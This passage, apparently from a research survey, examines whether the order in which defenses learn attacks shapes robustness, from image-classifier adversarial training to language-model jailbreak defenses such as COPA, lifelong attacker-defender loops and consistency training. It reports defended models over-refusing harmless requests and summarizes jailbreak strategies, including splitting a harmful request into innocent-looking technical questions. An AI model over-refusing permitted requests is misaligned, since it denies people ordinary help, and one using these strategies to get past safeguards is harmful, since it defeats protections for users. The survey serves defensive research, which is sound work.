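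In this comparison, the target-first network trains on more target data in total, so a gap between the two networks could reflect the extra data as well as the order of training. The test for first-exposure bias avoids this problem by giving both networks the same examples.

In the small-network experiments, the target task was to classify handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. The other data were the same kinds of pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. In the second phase, every fourth update used a new set of randomly labeled pictures, and the rest used the target task. In total, the target-first network made 120,000 updates on the target task, and the other network made 90,000.

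Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up clearly less accurate on the target task. The accuracy gap shrank sharply and almost vanished as Harwani and Zheng widened the networks. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gap in the narrow networks, because their performance had already leveled off. By the end, they had also largely forgotten the random labels, so early training can evidently hurt a network's later learning even after the network has forgotten most of what it first learned.

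To find out why width helps, Harwani and Zheng listed the units (the network's artificial neurons) that were most active on the random-label data at the end of the first phase, and those most active on the target data at the end of the second. They measured overlap by dividing the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap generally fell along with the gap as networks got wider. They propose that a narrow network has to reuse units that the early data have already shaped, which is hard late in training, while a wide one can use others, much as a new infection can recruit naive B cells and leave memory cells alone. The fact that overlap and the gap fell together doesn't prove that reuse causes the loss. With the strictest cutoff for "most active", overlap rose again in the larger networks. Harwani and Zheng also don't know why reused units would be hard to retrain.

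### The same test on language models

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model was trained on either English or an alternative (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three of every four updates used English and the fourth used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that started with an alternative finished with a clearly higher loss on English than models that started with English.

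The gap didn't vanish with size here. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to the larger models' larger training sets, which they say left every model with too little capacity. But their settings suggest that the models more likely had too little training. The smallest model was trained on about 2.9 bytes of text per parameter and the largest on only about 1.4. A common guideline for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, and a token usually covers several bytes.

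The amount of English also differed greatly between conditions. The last row of the table is for the remedy described below.

| Training | English updates, first half | English updates, second half | English updates overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Alternative first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Alternative first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

A model with more than twice as much training in English should be better at English, even if order makes no difference. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off, which would weaken this objection. But the language models were trained on so little text per parameter that their results are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the small-network results.

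### Exposure Therapy

Harwani and Zheng's remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes a little of the later data into early training. They sample 10% of the later data without removing it. Throughout training, each step has a 30% chance of using this sample instead of the scheduled data, so the method adds no extra steps.

In the billion-parameter models, Exposure Therapy lowered the loss on English for all four alternatives. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the alternative, so the models didn't improve on English just by getting worse at what they had learned first. But they also trained on 50% more English than before, and their training was split more evenly between English and the alternative. The published comparison doesn't include a model that received the same extra English only in the second half of training, so it doesn't show whether the early timing matters.

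Exposure Therapy also worked when English came first and the other data second, which is closer to how companies train their models. When the second phase contained no data from the first, Exposure Therapy made little difference to how well 100-million-parameter models learned code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish. In separate tests on text classification, smaller models needed more exposure, up to 20–30% of updates, to reach 90% of the target-first accuracy. Exposure Therapy would be difficult to use for a defense because it needs the later data in advance.

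### Overfitting or loss of plasticity

Researchers disagree about why early training can have these effects. Nikishin and colleagues blame overfitting to early data. According to Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the field has since moved toward causes that can be measured inside a network. These come under the heading of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. In simplified form, their definition is

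$$\text{loss of plasticity} = c_T(\text{network with earlier training}) - c_T(\text{fresh network})$$

where $c_T$ is the loss on the newest task after both networks have trained on it in the same way.

Large weights are one possible reason a network has trouble learning new things, since each training step changes them by a smaller proportion. Another is dead units, which output zero for every input, so training no longer changes them. Dormant units are still active, but far less than the average for their layer. A network may also come to represent different inputs with fewer independent features, which makes it harder to give those inputs different outputs.

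A network that has lost plasticity should learn every new task badly, whatever it learned first, whereas the content of the early data should matter if the network has overfitted to it. The blur experiments fit overfitting better, because early training on blurred pictures did more harm than training on noise, and training on upside-down pictures did no harm.

The best evidence for a general decline in language models comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. In all but the smallest models, training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. With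 enough training it became harder again in every model, though the effect was small. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\, P^{\,0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the model's token table. Larger models therefore hold out longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the time. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages can't be the whole cause. A decline of this kind depends on how long a model has trained and needn't favor whatever came first.

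None of the suspected causes accounts for all the results. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the average weight in a 106-million-parameter model shrank for twelve cycles after its plasticity began to decline. Their 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units didn't rise after the fifth cycle. Lyle and colleagues found that networks with relatively more dead units after a warm start didn't necessarily show a larger loss. They also point out that a warm-started network can fit its new training data perfectly and still do badly on pictures it hasn't seen, which isn't a failure to learn in the usual sense.

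Both explanations may be partly right. Early data could determine which features a network learns, and small effective steps could then keep it from replacing them. That would fit both the blur results and the success of restarting the learning rate.

### What would have to be true of safety training

Safety training is short, comes late and starts from a large pretrained model, so these results apply to it only under certain conditions.

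**The start of safety training would have to act as a new early period for the first attacks to leave a lasting bias.** A chatbot has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it sees its first jailbreak. If the network has only one critical period, it is long over by then, and in Achille's experiment, blur introduced late in training did almost no harm. A new sensitive period is more plausible where part of a defense starts untrained, such as the output layer of a new detector or the small set of added weights in LoRA fine-tuning.

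**The first attacks would have to be repeated many times.** Nikishin's agent made 100,000 updates on 100 data points, and Pawlak found the largest warm-starting losses when the first phase used only 2% of the pictures. A developer who makes many passes over a small set of early jailbreaks comes closest to these conditions. But a few epochs did some damage in Ash and Adams's experiment, so short training isn't automatically safe.

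**Training on earlier attacks is most likely to hurt when the later attacks are plentiful or very unlike the first ones.** When Ash and Adams trained a network on one set of images and then on another, the earlier training often helped if the second set was small and often hurt if it was large. When the two sets were dissimilar, it sometimes hurt regardless of the second set's size. Developers usually have few examples of a new attack, which suggests that earlier training on a related attack is more likely to help.

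**For the early bias to last, later training would have to be too gentle to undo it.** Pawlak's networks recovered least when the learning rate stayed low. If developers fine-tune a chatbot at a low learning rate to preserve its other abilities, they may also preserve what it learned from the first attacks.

**For the early bias to last, the model would have to lack spare capacity.** A bad start barely hurt the wide networks in Harwani and Zheng's experiments. Today's chatbots are vastly larger, though they also have far more to learn.

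Long pretraining could still reduce a large model's plasticity. Extrapolating from their small models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict that the decline begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. Plasticity also depends on pretraining settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. Models with more than the usual amount generally did better after fine-tuning on twelve tasks, including safety training, and some did so despite being slightly worse at predicting text beforehand. But a chatbot that lost plasticity in pretraining would learn every attack less well, regardless of the order in which it saw them.

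## Does the order in which attacks are learned change the final defense?

Developers usually train a defense against the attacks they know, release the model, and update it when someone finds a new attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this process, which they call continual robust training, in image classifiers. Their experiments clearly show that networks become less robust to earlier attacks as they are trained on new ones, but give less clear evidence about whether the first attack also leaves a lasting bias.

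### Training on attacks as they appear

Dai and colleagues allow the defender a short grace period after the discovery of each new attack. During that time the model may do poorly against the new attack, but afterwards it has to withstand all the known ones. They measure this by union accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly under every attack in the set. Because retraining from scratch after each discovery could take longer than the grace period, they trained each network for 100 epochs on the first attack and fine-tuned it for only 10 epochs each time a new one appeared.

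The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The main sequence of attacks was $L_2$, spatial distortion (which shifts pixels slightly), $L_\infty$ and recoloring. The table shows accuracy in percent for a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned only on the newest attack each time.

| Training so far | No attack | $L_2$ | Spatial | $L_\infty$ | Recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
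| $L_2$ | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| + spatial distortion | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| + $L_\infty$ | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| + recoloring | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

After training on $L_2$ attacks alone, the network's accuracy against spatial distortion was only 2.08%. Fine-tuning on spatial distortion raised that to 54.5%, but cut accuracy against $L_2$ attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. After the network trained on the two later attacks, its accuracy against spatial distortion fell to 3.93%, close to its original level.

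For three of the four attacks, the network's accuracy peaked right after it trained on that attack. The network did better against recent attacks than against its first, which is forgetting, the reverse of imprinting.

One network can defend against both spatial distortion and $L_2$ attacks, so the two don't simply conflict. When Dai and colleagues kept training a network on all the attacks introduced so far, it finished with 57.5% accuracy against spatial distortion and 66.2% against $L_2$.

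$L_2$ is the exception in the table, since accuracy against it recovered once the network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks. The two attacks are closely related, so training on one probably restores some of the defense against the other. In a sequence that began with $L_\infty$ and ended with $L_2$, accuracy against $L_\infty$ likewise fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, then rose to 44.9% in the last step. None of the later attacks was closely related to spatial distortion.

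The network trained first on $L_2$ attacks retained some robustness to them. It still withstood 45.45% of $L_2$ attacks after 10 epochs of fine-tuning on spatial distortion, and 44.17% after 25. A network trained only on spatial distortion withstood 5.5%, even though its test was slightly easier.

Fine-tuning on spatial distortion also lowered accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks from 28.4% to 6.1%, before the network had trained on any $L_\infty$ attacks. This fits the definition of negative transfer, although the lost protection had come from the network's earlier $L_2$ training.

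Forgetting was about as severe on CIFAR-100, where accuracy against spatial distortion rose to 30.8% but ended at 4.1%. It was much milder on ImageNette, where accuracy peaked at 73.1% and ended at 54.7%.

### How far an attack moves the outputs

Dai and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests how to reduce this forgetting. Let $h(x)$ be the network's outputs for a picture $x$, meaning the scores it gives to each category before choosing one. Let $C_A(x)$ and $C_B(x)$ be the sets of altered pictures that attacks A and B can produce from $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}_A$ and $\mathcal{L}_B$ be the network's average losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_A$ the larger. For $n$ randomly drawn pictures, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

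$$\mathcal{L}_A-\mathcal{L}_B \;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_A(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x''\in C_B(x_i)}\|h(x'')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

The constant $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the network's outputs change. The gap in loss between two attacks can't be much larger than $M_1$ times the combined distance the attacks can move those outputs.

The proof compares the most damaging picture that each attack can make, $x'$ for A and $x''$ for B. Their losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between their outputs. Going from one output to the other by way of the original picture's output can't be shorter than going directly, so

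$$\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2 \;\le\; \|h(x')-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x'')-h(x)\|_2$$

Averaging over the sample gives the sum in the theorem. The term $D$ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative:

$$D = M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

where $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 pictures, a maximum loss of 1 and $\rho$ = 5%, $D$ is about 0.014. The published proof seems to make $D$ too small by a factor of two, because the difference between two losses can be anywhere from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, but even the doubled figure is small.

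The theorem limits the gap between attacks, not the loss itself, so a useless network that gave the same outputs for every picture would have no gap. The theorem also describes a single network at one moment, so it doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do or whether order matters. Dai and colleagues list comparing a network before and after fine-tuning as future work.

### The regularizer

A regularizer is an extra penalty added to the training loss. The theorem suggests penalizing the distance an attack can move the outputs, so Dai and colleagues train on

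$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\bar{d}, \qquad d(x)=\max_{z\in C(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and $d(x)$ is the farthest that the current attack can move the network's outputs for a picture $x$. The penalty $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d(x)$ over the training pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty directly reduces only one of the two distances in the theorem, the one for an attack the defender already knows. The hope is that a network whose outputs are steadier under one attack will also be steadier under others.

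On CIFAR-10, the penalty largely worked as hoped. Adding it to training on $L_2$ attacks raised the network's accuracy against spatial distortion, which it was not trained on, from 2.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy against recoloring rose from 44.9% to 65.5%. Accuracy against $L_2$ attacks stayed the same, and accuracy on unattacked images fell by less than two percentage points.

The penalty also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on spatial distortion, the network lost 7.6 points against $L_2$ instead of 24.3. After fine-tuning on $L_\infty$, it lost 14.2 points against spatial distortion instead of 43.3.

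The next table compares ways of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 after all four attacks have appeared. "Replay" means the network also trains on older attacks, most often those it handles worst. "Worst attack" means it trains on whichever known attack does the most damage to each picture.

| Fine-tuning | $L_2$ | Spatial | $L_\infty$ | Recoloring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
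| New attack only, with penalty | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 |
| Replay | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| Replay, with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |
| Worst attack | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 |

Replay prevented more forgetting than the penalty did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Training on the worst attack worked slightly better still, but its last round took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for replay with the penalty.

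The penalty lengthened initial training by about a third according to one of the paper's tables, and about doubled it according to another. In the sequence that began with $L_2$, adding the penalty to replay raised union accuracy on ImageNette from 36.3% to 42.6%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 10.6% to 8.1%. Dai and colleagues suggest that withstanding several attacks is too hard on CIFAR-100, where even unattacked pictures are difficult to classify.

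The researchers also tried using random noise to measure how far the outputs move, because it takes less computation. This helped in the initial training but hurt in fine-tuning.

### One attack at a time or all at once

A developer who already knows all the attacks can train a new network on them together. The table compares this joint training with two sequences, one starting with $L_2$ and one with $L_\infty$. All the networks trained on the worst known attack for each picture, without the penalty.

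| Pictures | Training | $L_2$ | Spatial | $L_\infty$ | Recoloring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 57.6 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ first | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ first | 60.7 | 58.1 | 44.2 | 69.1 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Joint | 33.9 | 28.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ first | 39.3 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 33.6 | 14.6 |
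| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$ first | 34.4 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 36.2 | 18.6 |
| ImageNette | Joint | 81.2 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette | $L_2$ first | 77.8 | 68.3 | 41.8 | 69.9 | 41.4 |
| ImageNette | $L_\infty$ first | 79.0 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 54.2 |

Joint training had the highest union accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, although the sequence that began with $L_\infty$ came close. On CIFAR-10, that sequence beat joint training by four points. So a defense that learns attacks one at a time isn't necessarily worse than one that learns them together.

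Dai and colleagues highlight a different CIFAR-10 result, in which replay with the penalty averaged 58.9% over the four attacks and the best joint method averaged 54.5%. The joint method that trains on the worst attack still had higher union accuracy, 37.4% against 34.9%. Union accuracy matters more for security because an attacker can choose the method that works. However, that joint method took 61 hours to train, while the sequential network took about 27 hours in total.

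### Does the starting attack matter?

The sequence that started with $L_\infty$ ended with union accuracy 4 to 13 points higher on all three datasets. Its union accuracy was also higher when training used replay, with or without the penalty. Dai and colleagues write that the initial attack "seems to play a role" but leave open which first attack is best.

On CIFAR-10, each network also kept an advantage against its own first attack. The network that started with $L_2$ was 5.5 points better against $L_2$, and the one that started with $L_\infty$ was 6.4 points better against $L_\infty$. They were nearly equal against the other two attacks. On CIFAR-100, each network had a similar advantage of about five points against its first attack. These results are consistent with first-exposure bias, but on ImageNette the network that started with $L_\infty$ was better against all four attacks, including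 $L_2$.

But these experiments don't isolate order. The networks trained on the starting attack alone for 100 epochs, and each later update lasted only 10, so any advantage against the starting attack could come from the extra training. Harwani and Zheng's measure of primacy sensitivity has the same weakness. Training on whichever attack does the most damage may widen the difference in training. $L_\infty$ attacks usually do more damage here than $L_2$ attacks, so a network that added $L_2$ last may rarely have trained on it.

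Extra training could also explain the difference in union accuracy. $L_\infty$ was the hardest attack for every network in the table, and union accuracy can't exceed accuracy against the hardest attack. A network that trains for its 100 epochs on $L_\infty$ gets the extra training on the attack that most limits its union accuracy.

The two sequences aren't exact reversals, either. One runs $L_2$, spatial distortion, $L_\infty$, recoloring, and the other runs $L_\infty$, spatial distortion, recoloring, $L_2$, so recoloring changes position too. The attacks also adapt to the current network, so the two networks trained on different examples.

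Chance probably doesn't explain the larger differences. The tables have no error bars, but they appear to include two runs of each joint method on CIFAR-100. Union accuracy differed by no more than about one point between those runs.

On CIFAR-10, each network was still about 5.5 points better against its starting attack when fine-tuning lasted 25 epochs per new attack instead of 10. But the fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial training's starting rate. In Pawlak's experiments, early damage lasted longest when the learning rate stayed low, so a higher rate might have erased the advantage.

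Dai and colleagues may already have better data on the effect of order. They fine-tuned ImageNette networks on all 144 combinations of a starting attack and a new one, drawn from the same 12 attacks, so 66 pairs of different attacks appear in both orders. The published grids show only how much the penalty changed each result. The underlying scores would show how often the order mattered, although the networks still trained longer on the starting attack than on the new one.

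### A true reversal with two similar attacks

In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained classifiers on the same two attacks in opposite orders. The attacks were Goodfellow's single-step attack and the stronger many-step attack from Mądry and colleagues. They compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, AIR. As a network learns a new attack, AIR also trains it to match the outputs of its earlier version on randomly altered and blended copies of the new images. This preserves some of what the network learned before without storing any old attacks.

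| Pictures | Method | Tested against | Single-step first | Many-step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | Single-step | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | Many-step | 94.7 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Single-step | 34.9 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Many-step | 35.2 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | Single-step | 24.1 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | Many-step | 19.0 | 20.9 |
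| MNIST | AIR | Single-step | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| MNIST | AIR | Many-step | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AIR | Single-step | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AIR | Many-step | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AIR | Single-step | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | AIR | Many-step | 23.2 | 23.4 |

With ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks withstood an attack better when they trained on it last than when they trained on it first. In the notation used for first-exposure bias, with the single-step attack as A and the many-step attack as B, $O_A$ is negative and $O_B$ is positive, which indicates forgetting. On MNIST, a network that trained on the many-step attack and then the single-step one had only 2.6% accuracy against the many-step attack, compared with 94.7% for a network trained in the opposite order.

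Forgetting was usually worse when the harder attack came first. Zhou and Hua suggest that networks overfit to easy attacks because they are so simple to learn. They found the same pattern with two strengths of the many-step attack on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the strong version last withstood that version 39.4% of the time, while one trained on the strong version and then the weak one withstood the strong version only 10.9% of the time.

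The table's 34.9% for CIFAR-10 is suspicious and may be a copying error. The paper also gives this figure as the result of moving from the single-step attack to unattacked pictures. It would also mean that the network does worse against the weaker attack than against the stronger one, which shouldn't happen. The other results would still suggest forgetting without this figure.

With AIR, which stopped the network from forgetting, the order made a difference of about one point or less in all six comparisons. At least for these two attacks, then, the effect of order came almost entirely from forgetting. This is the best evidence so far against a first-exposure bias in classifiers. But both attacks change pixels within the same $L_\infty$ limit and differ only in how thoroughly they search. Two attacks from different families might interact differently, and the comparison doesn't include a third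 attack that neither network had trained on.

Zhou and Hua also propose that the forgetting occurs because learning a cluster of features for a new attack can disturb the cluster for an old one. In a visualization of a network's internal features, ordinary training put images of dogs altered by one attack in a different cluster from those altered by the other, while AIR put all the attacked dogs together. The visualization is only suggestive, but it fits the theorem, since a network whose outputs hardly change under either attack probably treats the two similarly.

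Vision transformers, another type of network, also forget. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained one on three attacks in turn and found that its defense against the earlier ones gradually weakened. For each new attack, their remedy adds a small component that chooses which parts of the network handle a picture. With this remedy, accuracy after a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet was 60.7% against the first and 64.1% against the last. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting as a major challenge also when developers have few examples of a new attack, which is often the case.

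### Language models

No published experiment seems to have trained copies of a language model on the same jailbreak families in opposite orders. The closest work trains a model on a series of attacks in one order.

Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of prompt injection, one after another. For each prompt, the model wrote several replies, an automated judge marked them safe or unsafe, and training made the safe ones more likely. The model also kept practicing on stored examples of earlier attacks. Each stored example has a safe reply $y_s$ and an unsafe reply $y_u$ to the same prompt $x$, and its margin is

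$$m = \log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a reply. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, with $\eta$ a constant, so the model mostly practices on the attacks it is closest to failing.

This limited forgetting, which Sood and colleagues measured as the change in the defense against each earlier attack between the time the model learned it and the end of training. Their method did 11.9 percentage points better than the strongest competing defense trained on the same sequence. Attacks using optimized strings, which weren't in the training sequence, succeeded less than 6% of the time against their method, compared with 74% against the undefended model. But the model learned the nine attacks in order of increasing complexity, and Zhou and Hua's classifiers forgot less when attacks went from easier to harder.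 The reverse order might have produced more forgetting.

In other studies, the attacks evolve along with the defense. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which an attacking model generates new jailbreaks and the defending model then trains to refuse the ones that worked. Researchers can't simply reverse such a sequence, because each round's attacks depend on the defender's earlier training.

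*DARWIN* (2026) describes a similar contest, in which an attacker collects jailbreak strategies and a guard model learns to detect harmful prompts. Later guards resisted the earlier attackers better than earlier guards did, showing no sign of the severe forgetting seen in image classifiers. The guard trained against the evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. Guards with the same training budget caught 89.6% after training on a fixed set of prompts from the final attacker, and at most 92.5% when a fixed attacker kept generating new prompts.

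This advantage probably came mostly from aiming new attacks at the guard's current weaknesses, rather than from introducing strategies gradually. In another version of the experiment, the attacker still evolved but got no feedback from the current guard. The guard then caught only 91.7%, no better than with the stronger fixed attacker.

The experiment by Sood and colleagues would be the easiest to repeat in reverse order because its attack prompts are fixed in advance, each type gets the same 30 training updates, and six other types of injection are already set aside for testing. Training on the nine types in the opposite order would show whether order changes the final defense against both those attacks and new ones. Giving both trained models the same further training would then show whether any difference lasts.

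## Which training methods prepare a defense for unseen attacks?

Every method of training a defense for unseen attacks depends on a guess about what those attacks will have in common with something the developers already have. The methods differ mainly in that guess.

| Method | What the model trains on | Assumption about new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response | Imitations of a few observed attacks | They will be variants of attacks that someone has already noticed |
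| Lifelong Safety Alignment | Jailbreaks from an attacking model | An attacking model can invent them first |
| Consistency training | Jailbreak prompts, paired with its own replies to the bare requests | They will wrap a request that the model refuses when it is asked plainly |
| Latent adversarial training | Ordinary inputs, with changes to its internal activations | They will disturb the activations in similar ways |
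| Principle-based training | Written rules about what to refuse | The rules will still apply |

Few experiments test these methods on a type of attack that was left out of training. Latent adversarial training has the best results on such tests, but it can make models refuse harmless requests more often, and a persistent attacker can still get past it.

### Learning from the first few examples

Rapid Response updates a defense after a new attack has succeeded and does not try to stop the attack's first use. Peng and colleagues assume that developers will notice some successful jailbreaks, and they measure how well a defense adapts to a handful of examples. A language model summarizes how an observed jailbreak works and writes imitations that ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Developers then fine-tune an input guard (a detector that checks only the prompt) on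 these imitations mixed with harmless prompts.

After the guard trained on imitations of one example from each of six attack strategies, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on withheld variants. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. The rules worked well on the familiar strategies but lost much more of their protection on the variants than the guard did, probably because they matched the text wrapped around the harmful request.

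The guard was given an example of every strategy, so these results show generalization only within families. Because the benchmark is public, anyone could test generalization across families by giving the guard examples of five strategies and testing it on the sixth. The over-refusal test was also easy. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep the system's original refusal rate, and they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a log of everyday conversations. Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks would be a harder test.

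Like weekly retraining of detectors, Rapid Response lets the first attacks through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be inadequate where a single harmful reply could do serious damage.

### Inventing the next attacks

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* trains one model to find new attacks before outsiders do, and another to refuse them. The attacker starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks. For each harmful goal, it analyzes why its earlier attempts failed, then proposes a new strategy and prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that succeeded, so it learns what works against the current defender. They then train the defender to refuse the successful prompts, and include 20,000 ordinary conversations in its training to keep it useful.

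In each of the experiment's two rounds, the researchers retrained the original defender instead of the latest one, to limit forgetting. The final defender therefore didn't learn the two rounds' attacks in sequence, so its results can't show whether the order matters.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. For the attacking model, a goal counts as a success if at least one of eight prompts works.

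| Attack | Original defender | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests disguised as code (from the ten papers) | 68.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New prompts from the latest attacking model | 73.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Simple Adaptive Attack (not in the ten papers) | 100.0 | 96.0 | 38.0 |

The attacking model's prompts, which the paper counts as unseen attacks, come from an attacker that the defender has trained against, so they are closer to withheld variants than to a held-out family. The better test uses five published attacks from outside the ten papers. The original defender already stopped three of these completely and let through less than 4% of a fourth, so only the Simple Adaptive Attack left much room for improvement. Even that result is uncertain because it depends on a rule-based judge, and a language model used as a second judge classified most of the attacks on the original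 defender as failures.

The attacking model went somewhat beyond its sources. Role-play and fiction made up about a quarter of the strategies that beat the original defender, but less than 5% of those that beat the updated one. Neutral technical language and hypothetical questions replaced them. One new strategy split a harmful request into a series of innocent-looking technical questions, much like multi-turn attacks that weren't in the ten papers.

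How far ahead a defender can prepare depends on the strength of the attacker it trains against. When the researchers used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chatbot as the attacker, it succeeded on only 8% of goals after the first round, compared with 73% for a larger reasoning model. The defender would learn little from a weak attacker, and people outside the company may use a stronger one.

### Treating a wrapped request like a bare one

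Consistency training needs examples of jailbreaks, but it tries to teach the model a more general rule, that text wrapped around a request shouldn't change the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and long lists of harmless requests. They kept the cases in which a model refused the bare request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained each model, in one pass over its examples, to answer the wrapped request with its own reply to the bare one.

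This version is called bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. Irpan and colleagues also tried activation consistency training, or ACT, which compares the model's activations and ignores its replies. Its loss is

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{bare})\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\theta$ the current ones. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts end with. The penalty on output distance that Dai and colleagues used for image classifiers has a similar aim, since it also keeps a network steady when its input changes.

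Irpan and colleagues generate new target replies from the model they are training because stored replies go out of date. If a developer changes its rules on what to refuse, training on old replies teaches the model the old rules. Replies written by an older, weaker model may also make the new model less capable.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent. ClearHarm and WildguardTest are sets of harmful requests. The last column is for harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

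| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | XSTest questions answered | Jailbreak-style harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT, fresh replies | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Same prompts, replies from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled them. As in the bakery example, every wrapped prompt in the training data ended in a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse any wrapped prompt. Consistency training could also include harmless wrapped requests with the right replies, but Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation. Over-refusal was much milder on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut successful ClearHarm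 attacks from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of jailbreak-style harmless requests the model answered fell only from 93.3% to 90.5%.

The evidence for fresh replies is mixed. On Gemini, replies from the previous model gave somewhat less protection than fresh ones but also caused less over-refusal. General knowledge scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with fresh replies on all three models where the researchers compared the two. Fresh replies had a much clearer benefit in a separate experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer), where the stored replies came from the far older GPT-3.5.

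The test is the main weakness in this evidence about unseen attacks. Irpan and colleagues mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones and reported a single success rate for both, so the results don't show how much protection carried over to the new ones.

### Correcting the model's own replies

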